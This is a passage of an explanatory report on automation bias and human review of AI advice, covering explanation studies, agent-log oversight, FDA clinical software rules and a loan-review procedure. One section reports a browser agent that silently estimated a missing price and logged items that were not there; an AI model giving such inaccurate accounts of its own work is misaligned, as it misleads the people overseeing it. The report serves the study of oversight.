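Explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect AI advice in a hiring task, even though recruiters can check a CV against a list of requirements. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five online experiments with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. Participants read 16 two-page CVs for the job of head of quality management at a car company and decided whether each applicant was suitable. Half of the CVs met all the selection criteria. Most participants also received advice, which was right for 75% of the CVs.

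Three of the experiments compared AI advice with and without an explanation. Two used heatmaps that coloured the words most important to the AI. The third used bar charts showing how fully the applicant met each criterion, and anything below 100% meant the applicant was unsuitable. The table gives the share of correct decisions. The last two columns combine everyone who received advice, explained or not.

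| Explanation | No advice | Advice only | Advice with explanation | When advice was right | When advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Heatmap, different time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Bar chart | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about ten points compared with no advice, close to the biased model's effect on the clinicians. Explanations did not reduce this reliance on wrong advice. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 75%, slightly above every group's average.

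The form of the explanations may be partly to blame. A heatmap can colour only words that are on the page, so it can't show that a qualification is missing. A bar chart is more promising when the AI wrongly rejects someone, because a single bar below 100% shows the recruiter which requirement to check. But if the AI wrongly accepts someone, every bar presumably reads 100%, so the recruiter has to check all the requirements, just as they would without the chart.

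Participants also rated the wrong advice they followed about as highly as the correct advice they followed. As in the hiring dashboard experiment, people's ratings were a poor guide to whether they caught errors.

### Records of an agent's steps

Some AI systems carry out a whole task instead of giving a single prediction. A computer-using agent, for example, operates a web browser to find information or place an order, and it can produce a log of its actions with screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, examined how well people check such logs. They ran three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that lets users edit its plan and take over the browser.

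In the first study, participants used the agent for three set tasks. Together they got a wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare annual aquarium passes with day tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items in the basket when there were two, and the participant believed it. Such a log is also an output of the system and can be wrong.

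Participants also found the logs long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three kinds of summary for a second study. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so some of the difference may come from harder questions. Several participants who accepted wrong answers wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, or similar to what they would have done. A flowchart encourages this judgement, because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each step correctly.

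For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log in a new display, where clicking on a requirement took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new display, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary log and 77% with the new display, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The counts in the first two rows below are also calculated from the published averages.

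| | Ordinary log | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The catch rate did not change. People found errors about 15% faster, although with so few participants the true effect on speed could be zero. They also became more confident in their judgement when they accepted a wrong answer, which could make them less likely to ask a colleague or look again.

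Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed to this confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own log, so a step wrongly logged as complete still got a tick. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new display. Several said they would not make that effort outside a study.

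The list of assumptions seems the most useful part of the design. It showed, for instance, which choice the agent had made when the question allowed several, and participants in the second study used it to find errors. A loan tool could include a line such as "No credit report found; used the average for similar applicants," which shows the officer a specific gap they can fill. Such a list still can't reveal a source the agent never considered, and one participant remarked that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

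### When explanations help

An explanation is most likely to help when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task again. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers on hard mazes, where following a suggested route was easier than finding one. They made little difference on easy mazes, which people could solve without them.

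Source evidence for a misread salary is easy to check, like a suggested route through a maze, because the officer can compare two numbers without assessing the loan. But nothing on the screen can prove that an applicant will repay. If an explanation attributes a refusal to "short employment history", the officer can check the employment dates, but not whether the tool gave them the right weight. In lending and hiring, explanations can therefore help reviewers find a wrong input much more easily than a wrong forecast.

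People may also benefit from an explanation without checking it. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025), members of the public read radiology reports. Some who first answered wrongly switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider their own reasoning.

Many positive results are harder to interpret. In a 2024 study, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved accuracy, but all the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to agree would also have improved accuracy.

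However, persuasion is not always bad. Suppose an explanation makes the loan officer more likely to follow the tool, so the catch rate falls from 40% to 35% and the false override rate from 2% to 1%. The bank then makes 42 wrong decisions per 1,000 instead of 49. The explanation has improved the bank's decisions overall, even though the officer is worse at catching errors. A developer may reasonably want this, but shouldn't describe the explanation as a safeguard against the tool's mistakes.

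The wider literature gives little reason to expect explanations or confidence scores to improve decisions by default. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Combinations lost accuracy when the AI alone was better than the person, and gained when the person was better. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to these results. The experiments used many kinds of explanation, so a well-chosen one could still help with a particular task.

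For the loan tool, this evidence favours showing the extracted income beside the payslip and listing missing documents on every file. A chart of the most influential factors is harder to justify unless the developer can name an error it would expose. The developer also has to decide whether officers should see this information before or after they form their own view.

### The US exemption for reviewable clinical software

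US law relies on a clinician's ability to review a system's advice when deciding which software to regulate. Since 2016, a statute has excluded some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device, and so from oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the FDA's current guidance, reissued on 29 January 2026, software must meet four criteria to qualify:

- it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings;
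- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing their judgement;
- its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language the software's intended use, its inputs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and any unknowns, such as missing data. The FDA advises putting the most important information first and avoiding information overload. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review.

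The X-ray models that Jabbour and colleagues used would fail the first criterion, so their experiment did not test exempt software. But the exemption rests on the same expectation, that professionals who can see the basis for advice will judge it for themselves. The hiring experiments are a closer parallel in one respect, because participants had the complete CV and the selection criteria, everything they needed to judge the advice. They still followed much of the wrong advice. They were not clinicians and had limited time, but the physicians who checked AI-drafted replies to patients also missed most of the errors.

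The expectation is more reasonable for some software than for others. A doctor can take seconds to check the basis for a warning that a prescribed drug conflicts with a recorded allergy. When software calculates a risk score for future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, the doctor can check those inputs but can't tell from them whether the score should be 10% or 20%. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a score like this if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, including independent review.

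The fourth criterion also concerns the software's purpose rather than clinicians' behavior, so a developer could supply everything the guidance recommends without measuring whether clinicians catch wrong advice. The guidance mentions that some developers may need usability tests. At a public meeting in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency has no specific recommendations on which tests would be sufficient, though it may ask for results when it doubts that software qualifies. The same official confirmed that software built on a large language model can qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. Such software can produce a fluent justification for almost any recommendation, so a test with deliberately wrong advice seems especially important.

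Reuter (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* that the FDA is considering a separate approach for medical devices that use generative AI and published a discussion paper in August. The approach in that paper would assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers have asked the agency to hold developers responsible for these devices' safety and performance, because they believe developers are best equipped to evaluate them.

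## Setting the steps of the review

A loan officer who can see the extracted income, the payslip and a list of missing documents still has to decide what to do with them. A developer can settle much of this in a written procedure that covers which files to review, whether to form a view before seeing the recommendation, what to check, what to record and how long to take. Most of these choices raise or lower the catch rate and the false override rate together. A step that makes officers more independent of the tool can therefore lead to more wrong decisions, especially if the tool is accurate.

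### Which files an officer should review

Besides measuring how people respond to AI predictions, the fact-checking experiments by Agarwal and colleagues addressed which cases should go to a person at all. Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability *x* that a statement is true. Anyone who simply follows the AI's likelier answer is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of cases that people get right when they see *x*. If accuracy is all that matters, the rule is to

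give the case to a person if *V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*), and otherwise let the AI decide

People do worse than the AI when they overrule confident predictions that are nearly always right. A perfectly rational person would never do worse, because they could always copy the AI.

The earlier example of 900 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring loan files shows how this works. The officer again corrects 40% of errors but wrongly changes 4% of correct recommendations.

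| | Right decisions, tool alone | Right decisions, tool and officer |
|---|---|---|
| 900 high-scoring files | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| 100 low-scoring files | 70% | 79% |

The bank makes 50 wrong decisions with no review, 68 if the officer reviews everything, and about 41 if the officer reviews only the low-scoring files. A real officer may not perform equally well on both groups of files, so the developer would have to measure the officer's accuracy on each.

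Agarwal and colleagues estimated *V* from people's answers, used it to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work, and tested all five in a second experiment. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's assessment. Hiding the assessment made no significant difference, presumably because an assessment close to 50% carries little information. Seeing the assessment did help when people had to decide every case, and showing it as one of three levels worked about as well as showing the exact figure.

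The experiment used GPT-4o. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the researchers estimate that the best arrangement would still send a substantial but much smaller share of cases to people, and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every case to the AI. However, the participants were laypeople checking facts, and they seldom had information about a statement that was unavailable to the AI.

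Professionals often do have outside information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The 2023 version of the study concluded that cases should go either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI, unless radiologists learn to combine the two kinds of information better.

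A low confidence score therefore shouldn't be a bank's only reason for a full review. The bank should also fully review any file containing a letter that the tool didn't read, whatever the score. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions may also prevent the bank from leaving any decision entirely to the tool, but it can still give every file a short check and only some a full review. It is uncertain whether a regulator would accept a check of a few seconds as human oversight.

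### Better models with the same people

A model can improve until its users no longer add anything to its work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a Yale University trial in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks. Each had one of 13 language models or no AI. Experienced professionals graded their work on a seven-point scale.

On writing and analysis tasks, people without AI averaged a grade of 3.5 and people with AI averaged 4.3. Merali also had the models do these tasks alone. The models' grades rose with the computing power used to train them, and the best models averaged above 6. But people with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. They seem to have improved the weaker models' work and made the stronger models' work worse, even though a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay for the task.

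However, this was not a test of review. Participants used a chatbot to do a task, and many may never have seen the complete answer the model produced when working alone. The flat line is also uncertain. Commenters on Merali's summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, pointed out that the individual models' averages are widely scattered and that two outliers could be responsible for the result. Merali replied that the analysis gives more weight to models with more participants and adjusts for task difficulty, but added that the mechanism is unknown.

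The trial is still a reason to be careful with instructions such as "use your judgement to improve the output." If the model is better at the task than the reviewer, it is safer to ask the reviewer to look for specific errors and otherwise leave the output alone.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Many people's first idea for preventing automation bias is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

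The figures below cover the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the correct answer is most reliable.

| | AI visible from the start | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 62% | 66% |
| False override rate | 4% | 6% |

Judging first seems to have made the radiologists more independent of the AI, whether it was wrong or right. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, these rates would result in 57 errors per 1,000 findings when its output is visible from the start and 74 when people judge first. Judging first would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong in more than a third of cases. With so few radiologists, chance could explain the differences in both rates, but the results don't support the idea that judging first is safer in general.

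The radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI, changing 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They found it useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, though this difference was not significant. The extra step added little time, with an average of 191 seconds per image against 189. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening a question they have just settled. Earlier studies they cite, done with laypeople, found that judging first helped marginally or made no difference.

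Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared deciding first with two other ways of making people pause. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others could see the suggestion only after deciding for themselves, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

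| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The pauses more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, and no type of pause did significantly better than another. People who worked without the AI still did far better on these questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that people who had to pause did worse when the AI was right. Their accuracy on those questions was about 67%, by a rough calculation from the averages, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. If the AI had been wrong 5% of the time instead of 25%, that loss would have outweighed the gain.

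Participants also found the interfaces with a pause more complex. When the AI was wrong, the pauses helped people find the right ingredient whether or not they enjoyed demanding mental work. But only those who enjoyed it did significantly better with the pauses at the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement.

Later results are mixed. According to the literature review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three such interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations when 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tried to make people think by showing them only part of an explanation. In two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, this reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but a full explanation worked better.

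For the loan tool, a compromise is to have officers note relevant facts, such as "employer announced a closure last week", but make no decision before they see the recommendation. They then have no earlier verdict to defend. This also fits the theoretical case for asking people only how far to adjust an algorithm's forecast. None of these experiments tested such a step, so the suggestion rests on judgement.

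Judging first can also show the developer whether officers know anything that the tool misses. To test this, officers would record a full decision on one file in 20 before seeing the tool's recommendation.

### Checking for errors in both directions

Banks have reason to concentrate on refusals, because applicants complain when they are refused but not when they are wrongly approved. However, an experiment on school marks suggests that reviewers leave errors of both kinds uncorrected.

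In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8, while others saw one with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI, then asked what mark the teacher would give. The table shows the average distance between the teachers' marks and the fair mark. A teacher who kept the 5 was 3 points away.

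| Original mark | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, or 22% of the distance with the human label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the true effect could be anything from a reduction of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41.

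Teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the original was too lenient, whichever label it had. Press coverage concentrated on the harsh marks, and Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* could give the impression that lenient errors were not a problem, because it reports that teachers corrected them "at similar rates regardless of the source". The article also reports that the AI label made teachers less likely to correct harsh marks, but the paper's main measure is the distance from the fair mark, not the share of teachers who made a correction. Both the article and the paper report that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to harsh AI marks. The paper adds that some of these differences are uncertain, so a bank shouldn't choose its reviewers on this basis.

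Some of the remaining distance may not have been a mistake. Some teachers said they consider illness or family circumstances when grading, and some may have given credit for effort. But the list made the fair mark easy to work out, and real errors are usually harder to see.

A loan procedure should therefore include at least one check that could turn a refusal into an approval and one that could turn an approval into a refusal. Goulas and colleagues found that errors in both directions survive without such an instruction, but they didn't test whether adding one helps. Even with both checks, overturning a refusal requires stronger evidence than overturning an approval because of the bank's costs.

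### The effort of recording a disagreement

Banks often ask officers to justify an override in writing but let them accept a recommendation with one click. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, examined a similar imbalance. They had 2,784 online workers check values that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had prepared the values themselves and planted errors typical of language models. Each participant checked ten tables, and the experiment varied three things:

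- whether participants who marked a value as wrong also had to enter the correct one;
- whether the first three values were all right or all wrong;
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75.

Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value. Neither the bonus nor the AI's early performance made a meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most people had no chance of getting it, so this result is weak evidence about stronger incentives.

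Having to enter the correct value made people mark fewer values as wrong, so they accepted more errors but rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for participants' characteristics and time spent.

Whether the extra work is a problem depends on how often the AI is wrong. The abstract presents it mainly as a problem because it made people miss errors, but more than half of the scored values in this experiment were wrong. If accuracy stayed the same, a fall of 3 percentage points in the catch rate must have come with a fall of 4 points in the false override rate. For a tool that makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, the same changes would mean one or two more missed errors and 38 fewer false overrides. An officer who wrongly overrides only 2% of correct recommendations has less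 room to improve, but extra paperwork could still do more good than harm.

The same reasoning applies to the finding that people sceptical of AI were more accurate. They caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. That tradeoff is worthwhile when most values are wrong, but may not be when 95% are right.

A bank could deliberately require more work for the overrides that are most costly to get wrong, such as approving an applicant the tool would refuse. This would harm applicants, because more wrong refusals would stand. Unless the bank has made that choice openly, it is better to require about the same effort to agree with the tool as to disagree. Another solution, which Beck and colleagues recommend, is to have one group of people mark errors and another correct them. At the bank, an officer could tick "income misread" and leave a support team to enter the right figure and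 run the tool again. Beck and colleagues leave open whether loan officers respond to extra documentation as their participants did.

Participants in the experiment caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding an accounting rule. This supports having officers compare the extracted income with the payslip, and suggests that a line in a procedure won't be enough for checks that need specialist knowledge.

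### How much time to allow

Evidence on review time is thin. In the emissions experiment, participants generally didn't slow down for errors, spending an average of 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 on right ones. After adjustment for other differences, people who took longer caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct values. Nobody assigned them to work slowly, so something else about them may explain the result. Beck and colleagues cite Rastogi and others (2022), who found that people stick more closely to an AI's answer when they have little time.

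This is a reason to avoid tight time limits on difficult files, but not to spend more time on every file. Suppose the bank compares income with payslips in all 1,000 files, at 15 seconds each, and selects 200 for a full review of 12 minutes each. That takes about 44 hours, compared with the earlier 100 hours for reading every file.

The procedure should also cover what happens when time runs out. If unfinished files default to the recommendation, the catch rate will fall on busy days and nobody will notice. An officer should be able to pass a file on without counting it as finished, although whether staff do this under pressure depends on their managers.

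### A one-page procedure for the loan tool

The table gives a possible procedure for the fictional loan tool. The officer would receive the middle column, and the last column is for the developer and the bank. The figures of 80%, one file in 20 and 12 minutes are invented, so the bank would have to set its own in a pilot, ideally one with seeded errors.

| Step | Text for the loan officer | Basis |
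|---|---|---|
| Check the income | "On every file, compare the yearly income the tool used with the payslips. If the tool misread it, tick 'income misread' and send the file to the support team." | Evidence: participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught most errors of this kind. Sending the file to another team follows their recommendation, which they did not test. |
| Select files for full review | "Do a full review if the screen shows a score below 80%, a document the tool did not read, or an irregular-income warning. Also do one if you know something relevant that is not in the file." | Evidence from other fields: Agarwal and colleagues on uncertain cases and *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* on outside information. |
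| Note outside information | "Before you open the recommendation, write down any important fact that the tool did not use. Do not decide yet." | Judgement. Radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues rarely changed a decision they had already made. |
| Decide first on a sample | "On one file in 20, the screen will ask for your decision before it shows the recommendation. You can change your decision afterwards." | Judgement. The purpose is to measure what officers know, not to improve these decisions. |
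| Check refusals | "If you see an irregular-income warning, work out the average income from 12 months of bank statements and follow the approval rule." | Evidence for checking both directions: Goulas and colleagues. The rule itself needs a trial with the bank's officers. |
| Check approvals | "If nothing in the file confirms the applicant's job, phone the employer." | As for refusals. The developer must also measure how often this sign appears in right and wrong approvals. |
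| Decide | "Change the recommendation only if a check or a fact gives you a specific reason. Otherwise keep it." | Mostly calculation: with an accurate tool, groundless overrides quickly outnumber corrected errors. The trial by Merali gives weak support. |
| Record | "Choose the main reason for your decision from the list, whether or not you agree with the tool." | Partly evidence: extra work for one answer made people in the emissions experiment choose it less. Equal effort as the remedy is judgement. |
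| Manage time | "Allow about 12 minutes for a full review. If you cannot finish, pass the file to a colleague. Do not accept the recommendation because you have run out of time." | Judgement. |

If officers can't complete all of these steps, the bank should raise the threshold for a full review before it drops the income check. The check takes only seconds and doesn't require the officer to judge whether the applicant will repay.

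## Training reviewers on the model's mistakes

The one-page procedure lists what a loan officer should check, but an officer who knows the steps can still miss a misread income on the hundredth file of the day. A developer could add practice cases in which the tool is wrong, so that officers see the kinds of mistakes it makes before they review real applications. Practice takes staff away from their work, though, and a bank might reasonably object that its officers already know how to judge a loan.

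### How much professional skill protects

Wrong advice misled radiologists despite their skill at judging mammograms in an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the published averages.

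| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over the last 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The most experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, but they still got over half of those images wrong. Experience made little difference to how often radiologists rejected correct suggestions, which was 18% to 20% of the time in every group. Copying the system would have scored 70% on the last 40 images, and only the most experienced group did any better. If the system were wrong 5% of the time, that group would score about 80% at the same rates, compared with 95% for the system alone.

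The experiment has several limits. The researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 images may have been hard enough that the radiologists would have got them wrong anyway. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same care. The system was simulated, so its mistakes may not resemble a real model's. It was also wrong on 30% of the last 40 images, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Radiologists who see an error once a week have fewer chances to become suspicious, so they might catch an even smaller share of the errors.

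Experience seems to help most against false alarms. The least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category. The 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern when an AI marked harmless features on brain scans as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both times. The study had only three readers at each experience level.

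There is less reason to expect training to protect reviewers when the AI misses a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was nothing to find. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

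*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and lay people 76%. Without AI suggestions, both groups made significantly fewer mistakes on these questions, and the groups did not differ significantly.

The sharpest contrast between novices and experts comes from a very small study. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians decided whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. About half had completed their medical training, and none had formal education in AI. Each reviewed four real cases, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviours in the notes and suggested a diagnosis.

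| | Right decisions when the software was right | Right decisions when the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in medical training | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Medical training completed | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

The difference in pattern was statistically significant, but it depends on ten decisions about two children. In one case, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism, which contradicted the software. If the pattern is real, qualified clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice and worse at accepting correct advice. Leroy and colleagues recommend training clinicians in AI but did not test such training.

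A bank should therefore expect its senior officers to catch more of the tool's errors than new recruits, but still to miss many. If it can't afford to train everyone, it should train the recruits first.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) is a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and the usual reference works.

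Half the physicians got ChatGPT's six recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of them. The trial's public registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify.

The physicians given unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases without planted errors and 76.1% of cases with them.

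These averages understate the harm because they cover all six cases, and only three contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was roughly twice as large, or about 29 points for the first-choice diagnosis. Physicians could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research. The loss was probably larger still among those who read the wrong advice.

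The course clearly did not remove the problem, but the trial can't show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians, also recruited only people who had trained in AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning by Sánchez (2026), treats simulated reading experiments and trials that lack the necessary comparison group as signals to follow up, not as demonstrations. Both the mammogram experiment and the trial by Qazi and colleagues fit that description as tests of whether training works.

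The course also dealt with language models in general. The researchers invented the errors, so nobody could have taught the physicians where to expect them. A developer with a log of its own model's errors can give reviewers more specific training on where to expect mistakes.

### Telling people about automation bias

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, reviewers should remain aware of automation bias. A flight-simulation experiment comes close to testing whether that awareness helps. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA, and Skitka and colleagues (2000) published it as *Automation bias and errors*.

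In the experiment, 144 students worked alone or in crews of two. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. All of them knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. The aid gave a wrong directive six times and failed to announce an event six times.

The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they must. A third group got the same order as the second and also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what errors of omission and commission are, and how to avoid them.

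People told they could check the directives followed an average of 3.8 of the six wrong ones. Those told they must check followed 3.3, and those taught about automation bias followed 2.6. Only this last group did significantly better than the others. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every directive, but this made no difference, and neither did having a second person in the crew.

None of these measures reduced errors of omission. On average, people missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. This makes sense because, without a directive on the screen, nothing reminded people of what they had learned.

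For a developer, the result favours briefly explaining automation bias to reviewers over ordering them to verify everything. The explanation takes almost no effort, but the third group still followed 43% of the wrong directives, even though they could check each one by glancing at a gauge they knew was accurate.

### Letting people experience failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared hearing about failures with experiencing them. They trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and flow rates.

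All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. In the 100-minute test that followed, 23 students encountered 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

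| | Only heard about failures | Experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

Practice worked very well against the kind of failure it included. Students who had only been told about failures caught up once they had experienced one, but in a bank that first failure would involve a real customer's loan. Practice with missed faults did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. An earlier experiment with the same simulation (Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, 2006) found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was on. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should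 include failures of each function that people rely on.

A larger experiment shows that seeing a single failure can be enough to make people check an aid more carefully. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 engineering students a newer version of the simulation and warned them to always cross-check. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one. In the two-hour sessions, the students who had seen a failure opened 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the others, and the difference did not fade as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses.

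Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of those five seem not to have properly taken in what they saw. A bank therefore shouldn't treat a log showing that an officer opened the payslips as proof that the officer checked them. The bank could instead have the officer type in the income from the payslips, which is a better check because it is hard to do without reading them.

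### Why the results conflict

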